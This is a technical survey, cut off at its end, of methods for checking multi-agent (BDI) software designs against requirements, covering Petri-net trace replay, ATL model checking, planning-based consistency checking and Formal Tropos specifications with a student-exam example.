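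Recent uses are mostly in robotics. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot whose safety function is a BDI agent checked with AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents for a robot's decisions because AJPF can check the same code that will run. The check happens before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

The properties in such checks are often about what an agent believes. One property in the 2026 paper is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without reaching its goal.

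## Checking agents' plans against required scenarios

Agents that never block one another can still fail to do something users asked for. For instance, if no plan collects the reviewers' preferences, every agent may finish normally while the committee assigns papers without knowing who wants them. To find such a fault before coding, a designer has to compare the agents' plans with the requirements. In Prometheus, the requirements are the scenarios and the goal tree, and the plans are part of the detailed design. The Prometheus Design Tool's static checks can report a goal that has no plan, but they don't check whether the plans carry out a scenario's steps in the right order.

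Design faults seem common enough to justify checking plans against required scenarios. In *Checking the Conformance of Requirements in Agent Designs Using ATL*, Yadav and Thangarajah (2016) cite a study of 14 agent programs in which 34% of the errors came from the design.

### Petri nets

The oldest of these checks relies on Petri nets, a graphical notation for processes that run side by side. A net consists of places (drawn as circles), transitions (drawn as bars) and arrows between them. Places hold tokens. A transition can fire if every place with an arrow to that transition holds at least one token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place its arrows lead to. The state of the net is the number of tokens in each place.

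Three patterns are enough for most designs:

- **Sequence:** one transition adds the token that the next one needs, so the second cannot fire before the first.
- **Choice:** two transitions need the same single token, so only one of them can fire.
- **Parallel steps:** one transition adds tokens to two places, and the transitions that follow can fire in either order.

A program can list every state that a net can reach and draw an arrow for each firing that leads from one state to another. In this reachability graph, each path from the start is one possible order of events. Two parallel steps give four states (neither done, only the first done, only the second done, both done) and two paths.

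A net can also test a sequence of events that comes from somewhere else. Suppose the requirement is to invite reviewers and then collect their preferences. The net has a place for each of these events and three places that record progress, with one token in "start":

| Transition | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | "start" and "invite reviewers" | "invited" |
| T2 | "invited" and "collect preferences" | "end" |

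To test a run, the program puts a token on the place named after the first event, fires any transition that can fire, and repeats this for the next event. The run "invite, collect" finishes with a token in "end". If the run starts with "collect preferences", nothing can fire because T2 also needs a token from "invited", so the program reports an error. In *Debugging Multi-Agent Systems Using Design Artifacts* (2002), Poutakidis, Padgham and Winikoff translated protocols into Petri nets so that a debugger could monitor the conversations of running agents.

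### From a scenario to a net

Abushark, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015), in *Early Detection of Design Faults Relative to Requirement Specifications in Agent-Based Models*, applied this idea to designs instead of running agents. Abushark, Winikoff and colleagues (2014) had outlined the method in the two-page *Checking The Correctness of Agent Designs Against Model-Based Requirements*. The method turns the scenario into one net and the plans into another, lists every run of the plans, and replays each run on the scenario's net.

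A scenario is a single sequence, but a design can satisfy it in several ways. If the scenario includes the goal "invite reviewers" and the goal tree splits this into inviting by email or through a web portal, a plan that posts only the email goal has done what the scenario asks. The translation therefore replaces each goal step with a choice between:

- the goal itself;
- its parent goal, unless the parent's subgoals are alternatives (an OR decomposition), because a scenario that names one alternative has already made the choice;
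- its subgoals, which means any one of them for an OR decomposition, all of them in any order for an AND decomposition, or all of them in the stated order if the goal tree gives one.

The translation treats subgoals of subgoals in the same way. Percepts and actions have no alternatives. For the review scenario of the conference system, the resulting net accepts the following:

| Step | Type | What the net accepts |
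|---|---|---|
| 1. Review phase | Percept | Only this |
| 2. Invite reviewers | Goal | This, "review", "invite via email" or "invite via portal" |
| 3. Send invitations | Action | Only this |
| 4. Reviewers' preferences | Percept | Only this |
| 5. Collect preferences | Goal | This or "review" |
| 6. Assign reviewers | Goal | This or "review" |
| 7. Give assignments | Action | Only this |
| 8. Review report | Percept | Only this |
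| 9. Collect reviews | Goal | This or "review" |
| 10. Get committee opinions | Goal | This or "review" |

The rule about parents can cause a false alarm. "Review" is the parent of all five goals in the scenario. If a designer writes one large plan that handles "review" and performs every action itself, a run of the design contains "review" only once. That satisfies step 2, but the net requires a goal again at step 5. Under the published formula, the program would report a missing step even though the design achieves the parent goal.

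### From plans to runs

A detailed Prometheus design lists each plan's trigger and its outputs, such as goals, messages and actions, but not the plan's body. The program starts at the scenario's first step and follows the links from trigger to plan and from plan to output, crossing into other agents wherever a plan sends a message. The resulting plan graph covers only the part of the design that the scenario can trigger. If several agents have the role responsible for the first step, each agent's plans become an alternative branch.

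An action changes the world outside the system, so no link leads from it to anything else in the design. For example, the design has no link from "send invitations" to the reviewers' replies with their preferences. The program fills this gap by adding a link from the action to whatever step comes next in the scenario. The check therefore cannot find an ordering mistake at that point, because the order comes from the same scenario the design is being tested against.

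The program then turns the plan graph into a Petri net in which plans are transitions and everything else is a place. If a plan posts several goals, the design doesn't specify their order, so the net represents them as parallel steps. A path through the reachability graph of this net is one run, or trace, of the design.

Before it replays a trace, the program deletes every element that the scenario's net doesn't contain. It then feeds the remaining elements to that net one at a time, as in the small example above. Abushark and colleagues list three ways in which a replay can fail:

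| What happens in the replay | Likely cause in the design |
|---|---|
| The trace ends before the net reaches its end | The run has fewer steps than the scenario |
| The net reaches its end and part of the trace remains | The run has more steps than the scenario |
| A new token arrives and no transition can fire | A step is missing, or the steps are in the wrong order |

In their example, the researchers put four faults into the plans for the review scenario. One plan posts both the email goal and the portal goal, although the goal tree makes them alternatives. The goal "assign reviewers" is missing. Two added elements, "handle ambiguity" and "send clarification", create runs that cover only part of the scenario.

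The design has 12,951 traces, and the replay found all four faults, which it classed as one wrong order, one missing step and two incomplete paths. In one trace, the system invites a reviewer by email, sends the invitations, receives and collects the preferences, and then gives out the assignments. The net requires "assign reviewers" before that last step, so no transition can fire. The replay of a trace stops at its first failure, so a designer should rerun the check after repairing a fault in case it hid a later one.

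### How many runs a design has

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of parallel steps. Two independent steps have two orders, three have six and ten have more than 3.6 million. Abushark and colleagues measured the effect on 21 artificial plan graphs whose branches alternated between choices and parallel steps. They varied the breadth (how much the graph widens at each level) and the number of levels, and left out cases that took more than a day on a desktop computer.

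| Breadth | Levels | Plans | Traces | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 1,847,560 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 33 | 6,810,804 | 38 seconds |
| 4 | 4 | 31 | 630,630,000 | 1.3 hours |
| 3 | 7 | 61 | 5,187,948,480 | 17 hours |

The number of plans is a poor predictor of running time. A design with 64 plans took four seconds, while one with 61 plans took 17 hours. In the larger test graphs, adding a level multiplied the number of traces by about 4 at breadth 2, 28 at breadth 3 and 250 at breadth 4. Extracting the traces took nearly all the time, while replaying more than five billion of them took under three minutes.

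Based on 15 years of building agent systems with industrial partners, the researchers consider a design with 33 plans quite large, and taking 38 seconds to check it is not a problem. However, checking a design of the same size could take over an hour if each plan started one more goal at the same time.

### Eleven altered designs

To find out which faults the method detects, Abushark and colleagues gave a corrected version of the review design to two people outside the team who had experience with BDI agents. They produced 11 versions of it, each with small changes.

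| Type of change | Designs | Defective | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added elements | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Deleted or renamed elements | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A goal replaced with its parent or a subgoal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 4 |

The method flagged four of the eight defective designs and none of the three sound ones, so it classified 7 of the 11 correctly. The paper's text reports 8 of 12, which doesn't match its table.

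All four misses were additions, and all happened because the program deletes everything that the scenario doesn't mention. An added element therefore usually disappears before the replay. For example, one participant inserted a goal called "optimise allocation" between two existing steps, and after the deletion the trace was identical to a correct one. The method did catch one addition, which made the trace longer than the scenario.

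An extra goal on the way to assigning reviewers may not be a defect, since a scenario doesn't list everything a system may do. But the same deletion would hide serious faults. Suppose a plan emails the reviewers' names to the authors as soon as the papers have gone out. The scenario has no such action, so the program would remove it from every trace and the design would pass.

The deletion is hard to avoid while the program checks one scenario at a time. A plan graph may include steps that belong to another scenario, and without the deletion the program would report them all as errors. Abushark and colleagues planned to check all the scenarios together, so that the program could flag steps that belong to none.

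*A Systematic Approach for Detecting Defects in Agent Designs* (Abushark, 2016) describes a later evaluation on more realistic designs. It covered 21 agent systems, including students' final projects, a simulation of oil production and an air traffic management system. The method found defects with few false alarms, though the paper is a short summary and doesn't give the counts. The thesis that followed, *A systematic approach for detecting faults in agent designs*, concludes that even a simple specification by fairly experienced developers is prone to defects, and that the method uncovers most of them.

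The thesis also covers a related method that Abushark, Thangarajah, Miller and Harland published in 2014, which compares plans with protocols instead of scenarios. The program translates the protocol diagram into a Petri net using the method of Poutakidis and colleagues, builds a plan graph from the plans and the messages between them, and replays every trace on the protocol's net. This finds, for example, a plan that sends an award before it has received any bids.

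### Searching states instead of listing runs

Yadav and Thangarajah objected that listing traces wastes effort. The number of traces depends on the design alone, so a scenario with three steps takes as much effort to check as one with 30. They also pointed out that the 2015 method had no formal definition of a correct design. Their alternative is a model checker, which explores states instead of listing traces. Ten independent steps can occur in over 3.6 million orders but produce only 1,024 states, because each step is either done or not done.

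Their program builds one state machine that accepts every valid version of the scenario, and another for each plan. It then combines them into a model in which a "requirements agent" follows the scenario while the design's own agents carry out their plans. The requirements agent moves on only when an agent with the right role does what the current step requires. For example, if the scenario assigns the goal "participate" to the bidder, the requirements agent doesn't move on when an auctioneer posts that goal.

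The property to check is written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can describe what a group of agents can bring about. It requires that the design's agents, acting together, can get the requirements agent to the end of the scenario.

Yadav and Thangarajah asked Abushark's group to run the older program on the same designs. The older program was faster than the model checker on two small designs (0.11 against 1.2 seconds, and 0.13 against 1.8). With one more level added to each design, the model checker was faster. It took 5.5 seconds on one, against about 71 for the older program. On the other, it took 97.5 seconds, and the older program was still running after four and a half hours.

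### Consistency as a planning problem

Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina (2017), in *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning*, replaced the model checker with an automated planner. A planner receives an initial state, a goal state and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one state to the other. (This sequence is usually called a plan, but "solution" avoids confusion with the agents' plans.)

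The definition of consistency has three parts:

1. A trace realises a scenario if it is a concatenation of pieces, one for each step in order. For a percept or an action, the piece is that element. For a goal, it is the goal itself, or whatever achieves all of its subgoals (AND) or one of them (OR), down to any depth of the goal tree.
2. A run of a design is any interleaving of its plans in which every posted goal is later taken up by exactly one plan.
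3. A design is consistent with a scenario if some trace that realises the scenario is a subsequence of some run, meaning that it remains after the deletion of other elements from the run.

In symbols, a design D is consistent with a scenario S and a goal tree T if

∃σ ∃τ: σ is a run of D, τ realises (S, T), and τ is a subsequence of σ.

Unlike the 2015 translation, this definition doesn't accept a parent goal in place of the goal that the scenario names.

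The planner needs only three actions to search for such a run:

| Action | When the planner may use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| handleGoal | A goal is pending and some plan can handle it | The plan becomes active and the goal is no longer pending |
| generateGoal | An active plan has a subgoal that it hasn't posted yet | The subgoal becomes pending |
| progressStep | The design has met the current step of the scenario | The next step becomes current |

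Once the design has met a step, the planner cannot use the first two actions until it applies progressStep. The planner succeeds when it reaches a dummy step called "finish" after the last real one. Percepts and actions count as goals in this encoding.

In the paper's example, a bookseller's scenario starts with a purchase request. The system then checks the inventory, tries to get payment, tries again after a failure, and sends the item. In the design, the plan that handles the request posts only the goals "get payment" and "send item". The planner uses this plan for the first step, but nothing in the design posts "check inventory" for the second. The planner therefore finds no solution, and the design fails the check.

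In the published formal definition, a run lists a goal once when a plan posts it and again when another plan takes it up, so a single payment attempt would satisfy a scenario that requires two. The encoding prevents this by not counting a goal for a second step until a plan posts it again. However, the encoding makes only the scenario's first step available at the start. The conference review scenario has two later percepts that no plan produces, so the planner would get stuck at the reviewers' preferences. Adding a plan that posts the later percepts as goals works around this.

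The 2015 method fails on designs with loops, because a design that can, for example, retry a payment indefinitely has infinitely many traces, but the planner needs to find only one. To allow for loops, Yadav and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no record of whether a goal is pending with a counter. Posting a goal adds one, and a plan that takes up the goal subtracts one, so the counters behave like tokens in a Petri net.

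### Locating the faulty step

When a planner finds no solution, the designer gets little information about what went wrong. One remedy is to check the first step of the scenario alone, then the first two, and so on. The first shortened scenario that has no solution ends in the step that the design cannot reach.

Yadav and colleagues also added two actions to the planner. skipStep treats the current step as done, and swapStep exchanges it with the next one. Each has a cost of 100, compared with 1 for an ordinary action, and the planner searches for the lowest-cost solution, so it should use them only when nothing else works. For the bookseller, it can skip "check inventory" and complete the rest, which shows the designer that this step is missing from the plans.

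The suggested repair can be misleading. Swapping two steps has the same cost as skipping one, and skipping leaves one step fewer to complete. If a design performs two steps in the wrong order, the planner may therefore report that a step is missing rather than out of order. The printed version of swapStep also never makes the later step current, so the planner doesn't confirm that this step happens.

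The penalty of 100 can also be too small. Yadav and colleagues write that any large positive number will work, but it has to exceed the number of ordinary actions that a skip could save. If a sound design needs more than 100 actions to reach one step, the planner will skip that step and report a fault that doesn't exist. A cautious designer would raise the penalty for larger designs. The paper doesn't test how often the suggested skip or swap points to the real mistake.

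### Results on 16,088 problems

The researchers generated 50 random designs in each of 36 categories and wrote scenarios of different lengths for every design. This produced 16,088 problems, some consistent and some not. They tested the planner Fast Downward and two model checkers, MCMAS, which handles ATL, and NuSMV, which is also used to check Tropos requirements. Each program had ten minutes per problem. The table shows the share of problems that each program finished in six of the categories.

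| Average number of plans | Height of the design | Most plans per goal | Most goals per plan | Fast Downward | MCMAS | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 57 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 87% | 78% | 25% |
| 187 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 66% | 22% | under 5% |
| 200 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 17% | under 5% |
| 38,943 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 52% | under 5% | under 5% |

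The planner finished every problem for designs with about 200 plans and height 8, but only two thirds for designs with about 187 plans and height 16. Its running time depended mainly on the scenario's length, whereas a model checker first has to build a model of the whole design. The number of plans per goal hardly affected the planner because it picks only one plan for each goal. More goals per plan slowed it down because a run has to handle all of those goals. In the category averaging 17 plans, the mean times were 0.3 seconds for the planner, 1.3 seconds for MCMAS and 22.3 seconds for NuSMV.

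The 52% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report consistent and inconsistent designs separately. A planner can stop at its first solution, but it must rule out every possibility to show that none exists. Most of the timeouts may therefore be on inconsistent designs, which are the ones designers need to know about. All the random designs were trees, so none contained a loop, and the paper gives no timings for the version with counters.

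### Every run or some run

The speed comparisons between these methods do not account for a difference in what they check. Abushark and colleagues test whether every run of the design fits the scenario, while the 2016 and 2017 definitions require only that some run does. Part of the speed comes from this weaker requirement, because a search can stop at the first run that fits.

A small design shows the difference. The scenario has three steps: the percept "reviews complete", the goal "make decision" and the goal "notify author". Consider four versions of the plans:

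| Design | Possible runs after "reviews complete" | Every run fits? | Some run fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One plan posts both goals | Decide, notify; or notify, decide | No | Yes |
| B. One plan posts "make decision", and the plan that handles it posts "notify author" | Decide, notify | Yes | Yes |
| C. As B, but a second plan can respond to the percept by asking for another review | Decide, notify; or ask for another review | No | Yes |
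| D. As B, but no plan posts "notify author" | Decide | No | No |

Design A is faulty because an author could hear the result before anyone has decided it, yet the design conforms to the 2017 definition. Yadav and Thangarajah's own auction example has the same flaw. One plan posts "identify winner" and "announce winner" without ordering them, so the auctioneer could announce a winner before identifying one, and the design still conforms.

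Design C is sound, since a paper with contradictory reviews may well need another one. The all-runs check still reports it, because the run that asks for another review ends too early. Two of the four faults in the 2015 example are of this kind, and a real system might need to ask reviewers to clarify their preferences. Under the 2017 definition, only the missing goal "assign reviewers" would count as a fault. The added elements are not faults if another run completes the scenario, and a run that invites a reviewer through both channels still contains an invitation by email.

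Checking that some run satisfies the requirement is suitable for a scenario, which is only one example of acceptable behaviour. Protocols, as in the 2014 method, and prohibitions such as "never notify an author before the decision" should be checked against all runs.

The choice of check also depends on the stage of the design. While the order of a plan's goals is still open, design A can become a correct program if the programmer posts "make decision" first and waits for the result, and the some-run check confirms that this is possible. The all-runs check is safer before the design goes to a programmer who may not know about the required order, because it covers whatever the programmer might do.

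Both checks ignore context conditions, the conditions that determine which plan an agent can use in a given situation. The all-runs check may therefore report runs that could never happen, and the some-run check may accept a design because of a run that needs plans whose conditions are never true together.

A designer can ask both questions. Yadav and Thangarajah provide a second formula that finds the runs in which the scenario never completes. They write that these runs aren't necessarily faulty but that designers should see them. For design A, the formula would return the run that notifies first, and for design C, the run that asks for another review. The designer would repair A and leave C alone. Yadav and Thangarajah report no timings for this formula, so it is unclear how much of their method's advantage over the 2015 method would remain if a designer used both formulas.

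Agentproof also checks that its ordering rules hold in every run of a workflow graph, which suits safety rules. But it follows impossible branches, which can cause false alarms just as ignoring context conditions can.

### Recording the permitted variations

An all-runs check would raise fewer false alarms if the requirements recorded which variations are acceptable. Thangarajah, Jayatilleke and Padgham (2011) had already proposed a format for recording them in *Scenarios for System Requirements Traceability and Testing*. It extends Prometheus, where designers ordinarily describe a scenario's variations in free text, by giving each variation a list of permitted sequences of percepts and actions. If a book is out of stock, for example, the system must tell the customer and order more copies. Either action may come first, so the list contains two sequences. A program that replayed traces against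 such lists could accept design C once the designer added the request for another review as a variation.

The same proposal generates an outline of the plans from the goal tree, which prevents some mismatches. For a goal whose subgoals are all necessary, the tool creates a plan that posts every subgoal, as in design A. If the order of the subgoals matters, the designer still has to add it, and a check that only tests whether some run matches the scenario won't reveal that the order is missing.

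Activity diagrams can also describe more than one acceptable run, because they can show choices and parallel steps. In Abushark's 2016 version of the method, the program first turns the scenario and the goal tree into an activity diagram, then turns that diagram into a Petri net. Abushark, Miller and colleagues also published a journal article that year on specifying requirements as activity diagrams.

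Members of the group later moved from checking designs to testing running programs. As early as 2011, Thangarajah and colleagues tested a finished system by triggering a scenario and comparing the system's actions with their lists of permitted sequences. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, replaced scenarios with short statements of what users and the system need. They tested a simulation, already in practical use, of how civilians behave in a bushfire, and found requirements that it didn't meet. Their tests distinguish, among other things, a plan whose preconditions never hold from one that runs but produces the wrong actions, a distinction that can't be made from a design without plan bodies.

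*A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2023) added a way to judge the tests. A tool called PITest makes small changes to the program, much as the two participants did to the review design in 2015, and counts how many the tests detect. The tests cover only the situations somebody thought to set up. They also need a finished program, so they would reveal a missing step such as "assign reviewers" much later than a check on the design would.

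## Writing requirements in Formal Tropos

A design can carry out every scenario and still fail its users, because the scenarios may be wrong or incomplete. Formal Tropos is a language for writing requirements precisely enough that a program can look for such problems before anyone has designed an agent. The analyst starts with a Tropos diagram of the people involved and adds formulas about when each goal arises and what counts as achieving it.

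*Specifying and Analyzing Early Requirements in Tropos* (Fuxman, Liu and colleagues, 2004) explains Formal Tropos with an example about students who take exams and the teacher who marks them. The example contains no software and, like the early requirements phase of Tropos, describes an organisation as it stands.

### Dependencies in i*

Tropos takes its diagrams from i*, a notation for recording why people want a system as well as what it should do. In *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* (1997), Yu describes organisations as networks of actors who depend on one another. The actor who relies on another is the depender, the other actor is the dependee, and Bresciani and colleagues call what passes between them the dependum. Depending on others lets an actor achieve goals that would be difficult or impossible alone, but leaves it vulnerable if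 the dependee fails to deliver.

Yu distinguishes four types of dependency by who makes the decisions, with a person organising a meeting as the example:

| Type | Who decides what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The dependee chooses how to achieve it | The organiser depends on participants to attend, and how they manage that is up to them |
| Task | The depender prescribes the procedure | A scheduling program depends on the organiser to enter a range of dates in a set way |
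| Resource | The dependee only has to supply something | The organiser needs participants to agree to a date, and has to find another if they refuse |
| Softgoal | The depender judges whether the result is good enough | The organiser wants assurance that an important guest will come, and decides whether a phone call is enough |

Tropos calls tasks "plans", but Formal Tropos keeps the i* word.

The exam diagram has two actors, a student and a teacher. The student wants to pass the course and keep her integrity. The teacher wants to teach the course, give exams and attract students. The student depends on the teacher for lectures and for a mark on each exam. The teacher depends on the student for an answer to each exam and for honesty, which is a softgoal.

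Links inside each actor show how its goals relate. A means-ends link connects a goal to one of several ways of achieving it, as when a student can pass the course by passing its exams or by doing a research project. A decomposition link connects an element to a necessary part, as when passing an exam consists of taking it and getting a passing mark. A contribution link shows that one element helps or hinders another. Fuxman and colleagues added prior-to links and cardinalities to i* as annotations. A prior-to link shows order, such as taking an exam before getting a passing mark, and a cardinality gives the number of instances allowed.

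Even with these additions, the diagram cannot show when a dependency arises or ends. The arrow for the mark looks the same before the student sits the exam, while she waits for the result and after she has it, yet her expectations differ at each stage. Before the exam she might still switch to the research project, but she is very unlikely to do so once she has a passing mark. The diagram also does not specify whether a teacher can mark an exam that the student never handed in, or change a mark later.

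### The outer layer

A class declaration in Formal Tropos has two layers. The outer layer resembles a class in an object-oriented program. Each actor, goal, softgoal, task, resource and dependency in the diagram becomes a class, and the analyst adds entities for things without goals, such as courses and exams. If ten students each want to pass three exams, the model needs 30 instances of the class PassExam.

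The outer layer of the student's dependency on the teacher for a mark has these parts:

| Part of the declaration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Resource Dependency Mark` | The class is called Mark, and one actor has to supply something to another |
| `Depender Student` | The student needs the mark |
| `Dependee Teacher` | The teacher has to supply it |
| `Mode achieve` | The student expects to reach a state in which she has the mark |
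| `constant exam : Exam` | The exam that the teacher has to mark |
| `constant gpm : GetPassingMark` | The student's goal of getting a passing mark, which is her reason for wanting one |
| `passed : boolean` | Whether the mark is a passing one |

The two attributes labelled `constant` keep their initial values. The attribute `passed` can change because the teacher may re-evaluate the exam. The keyword `optional` allows an attribute to have no value.

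The mode describes how the actor expects the goal or dependency to be fulfilled. Passing an exam has the mode `achieve`, since the student wants to reach a state where she has passed. Integrity has the mode `maintain`, since she must never cheat. The mode `achieve&maintain` combines the two, and `avoid` means that the condition should never occur.

### The inner layer

The inner layer adds constraints on each instance over its lifetime. Creation constraints apply when an instance is created, which for a goal is the moment an actor begins to want it. Fulfilment constraints apply when the actor achieves the goal or receives what it depended on another actor to provide. Invariants apply throughout the instance's lifetime.

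A keyword gives the logical force of each creation or fulfilment constraint. The first paper on the language, by Fuxman, Pistore and colleagues, *Model Checking Early Requirements Specifications in Tropos* (2001), illustrates them with car insurance:

- `condition` marks a necessary condition. A customer can begin to depend on the insurer to cover damages only if the car isn't running.
- `trigger` marks a sufficient condition. The same dependency arises whenever the customer files a claim.
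- `definition` marks a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

Together, these two constraints on the insurance dependency rule out any claim for a car that still runs, such as one with only a dented door. Every claim creates the dependency, and the dependency cannot arise while the car runs. Constraints in Formal Tropos restrict the people in the model as well as any software.

The analyst can also record who imposes a constraint. For example, the rule that a repair is finished only when the car runs is labelled `for depender` because the customer requires it, while the garage might consider the repair finished even if the car doesn't run.

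### Operators and predicates

The constraints are formulas in temporal logic. Formal Tropos writes "next", "eventually" and "always" as X, F and G, adds "until" (U), and gives each operator a counterpart about the past:

| Future | Past | Meaning of the past operator |
|---|---|---|
| X p | Y p | p held in the previous state |
| F p | O p | p holds now or held in some earlier state |
| G p | H p | p holds now and held in every earlier state |
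| p U q | p S q | q held in some past state, and p has held since then |

The quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is") range over the instances of a class. Four predicates refer to events in an instance's life. JustCreated(t) is true if t exists now but did not exist in the previous state, and Changed(t) is true if the value of t differs from its previous value. Fulfilled(t) is true if t has been fulfilled, and JustFulfilled(t) is true only in the first state where Fulfilled(t) is true.

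Most constraints need no temporal operators, because the keywords and modes already determine when a formula applies. If p is the fulfilment condition of a class D, the two main modes have these meanings:

- `achieve`: for every instance d of D, JustFulfilled(d) → p
- `maintain`: for every instance d of D, Fulfilled(d) → (G p ∧ H p)

Under the `maintain` rule, a student's integrity counts as fulfilled only if she never cheats, before or after the current state.

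Neither rule requires anyone to fulfil anything. An analyst who gives Mark the mode `achieve` has specified what must be true when the student gets her mark, but a run in which the teacher never marks the exam breaks neither rule. To test whether marks arrive, the analyst has to write a separate formula, such as "every Mark is eventually fulfilled".

### Translating the links

Many constraints follow from the diagram. Fuxman, Liu and colleagues (2003) proposed guidelines for deriving them, and the 2004 paper gives these rules:

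| In the diagram | Constraint | In the exam example |
|---|---|---|
| Any means-ends or decomposition link | Creation condition on the subgoal: the parent exists and is not yet fulfilled | A student takes up an exam only if she hasn't yet passed the course |
| Means-ends links | Fulfilment condition on the parent: at least one subgoal is fulfilled | Passing the course requires exams or a project |
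| Decomposition links | Fulfilment condition on the parent: all subgoals are fulfilled | Passing an exam requires taking it and getting a passing mark |
| Parent and subgoal with the same attributes | Invariant on the subgoal: the owner and the shared attributes match | The student who takes the exam is the one who wants to pass it |
| One-to-one link | Invariant on the subgoal: each parent has at most one | Each goal of getting a passing mark has at most one Mark |
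| Prior-to link between two subgoals | Creation condition on the later one: the earlier one is fulfilled | The goal of getting a passing mark arises after the student has taken the exam |

The fulfilment rules produce only necessary conditions, so achieving all the subgoals allows the parent goal to be fulfilled but doesn't guarantee it. An analyst who wants fulfilment to follow automatically has to replace `condition` with `definition`. The rules don't cover contribution links, so the fact that fair marking helps a student to pass has no effect on the formulas.

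The inner layer of Mark has five constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Invariant: gpm.exam = exam ∧ gpm.actor = depender | The mark is for the same exam and the same student as the goal it serves |
| Invariant: ¬∃ m : Mark (m ≠ self ∧ m.gpm = gpm) | No other Mark serves the same goal |
| Creation condition: ¬Fulfilled(gpm) | A student who already has a passing mark doesn't ask for another |
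| Fulfilment condition: ∃ im : InitialMarking (im.exam = exam ∧ im.actor = dependee ∧ Fulfilled(im)) | The student can receive the mark only after this teacher has finished the initial marking of this exam |
| Fulfilment trigger: G (Changed(passed) → ∃ r : ReEvaluation (r.mark = self ∧ JustFulfilled(self))) | From this moment on, the result changes only because of a re-evaluation |

The word `self` refers to the instance that has the constraint. The rules supply everything except the trigger, which the analyst has to write because the diagram contains nothing about changing marks.

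The trigger is also the hardest constraint to get right, and the published version seems to have two mistakes. It applies JustFulfilled to the mark (`self`), but the intended meaning requires applying it to the re-evaluation (`r`). And a trigger is only a sufficient condition, so a fulfilled mark can still change for no reason, which a necessary condition would prevent.

### Constraints, assertions and possibilities

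The formulas so far have been constraints, which define the valid runs. An analyst can instead label a formula as an assertion or a possibility, which tests the model without restricting its runs. An assertion should hold in every valid run, and a possibility should hold in at least one. This resembles the distinction between checking that a property holds in every run of an agent's plans and checking that it holds in some run.

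With constraints C₁ to Cₙ, an assertion A passes if

C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → A

is true in every run, and a possibility P passes if some run satisfies

C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ P.

Two assertions about the exam model are that every mark has a corresponding answer and that a student who keeps her integrity cannot pass without studying. One possibility is that a student passes an exam and still considers the marking unfair.

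An extra constraint can make a failed assertion pass, but it can also make a possibility fail. If the constraints contradict one another, no run is valid, so every possibility fails and every assertion passes because no run can violate it. An analyst who writes only assertions could mistake such a model for a correct one.

The same formula can serve as a constraint or as an assertion to test. If two formulas seem to express the same requirement, the analyst can impose one as a constraint and test the other as an assertion. A run that satisfies the constraint but violates the assertion shows a situation the analyst hadn't considered.

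### A mark that changes

To show how a model develops, Fuxman and colleagues start again with a few classes and no constraints, and add requirements one at a time. A tool searches for runs that reveal problems, but these runs are short enough to follow by hand.

The task PassExam has an attribute `pc`, which refers to the goal of passing the exam's course.

| Class | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
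| PassCourse | Fulfilment definition: ∀ x : Exam (x.course = course → ∃ p : PassExam (Fulfilled(p) ∧ p.pc = self ∧ p.exam = x)) | A student passes the course when she has passed every exam in it |
| PassExam | Creation condition: ¬Fulfilled(pc) | She hasn't passed the course already |
| PassExam | Invariant: pc.course = exam.course ∧ pc.actor = actor | The exam belongs to that course, and the same student wants to pass both |
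| PassExam | Fulfilment condition: ∃ m : Mark (Fulfilled(m) ∧ m.passed ∧ m.exam = exam ∧ m.depender = actor) | She can pass the exam only if she has a passing mark for it |

The paper's text describes a passing mark as sufficient for passing the exam, but the keyword makes it only a necessary condition. In this model, if a course has no exams yet, the formula for PassCourse is true for every student, so they all pass at once.

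The constraints allow a run in which the teacher gives a passing mark, the student passes the exam, and the value of `passed` then switches back and forth between true and false. This assertion fails in that run:

```
∀ pe : PassExam (Fulfilled(pe) →
  ∃ m : Mark (m.exam = pe.exam ∧ Fulfilled(m) ∧ m.passed))
```

Fuxman and colleagues therefore add an invariant to Mark, which fixes the result once the student has received it:

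```
Fulfilled(self) → (passed ↔ X passed)
```

The assertion requires a passing mark for the same exam but doesn't require that the mark belong to the same student. With two students in the model, one student's passing mark would hide the change in the other's mark. Adding `m.depender = pe.actor` fixes this.

### A mark without an answer

Next come two constraints on the teacher's task GiveExam:

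| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Creation condition: ∃ p : PassExam (p.exam = exam) | The teacher gives an exam only if some student wants to pass it |
| Fulfilment condition: ∀ a : Answer ((a.depender = actor ∧ a.exam = exam) → ∃ m : Mark (Fulfilled(m) ∧ m.depender = a.dependee ∧ m.dependee = actor ∧ m.exam = exam)) | The teacher finishes the task only after marking every student from whom an answer is due |

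In one valid run, a student gets a mark and passes the exam although no Answer ever exists. The repair is a creation condition on Mark:

```
∃ a : Answer (a.depender = dependee ∧ a.dependee = depender ∧
  a.exam = exam ∧ Fulfilled(a))
```

The roles are reversed because the student depends on the teacher for the mark, while the teacher depends on the student for the answer.

This repair creates a new problem, which the paper doesn't mention when it describes this step. GiveExam ends only when every expected answer has a mark, and now a mark requires an answer that the student has handed in, so one student who registers and never turns up can keep the teacher from ever finishing. Before the repair, the teacher could have given that student a failing mark. Limiting the fulfilment condition to answers that students have handed in would fix this, but then the teacher could finish before anyone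 had handed in anything. The model needs a new event for the end of the exam.

### Waiting for a student who never committed

The creation condition on GiveExam might seem to guarantee that the teacher waits only for students who want to pass. The corresponding assertion is:

```
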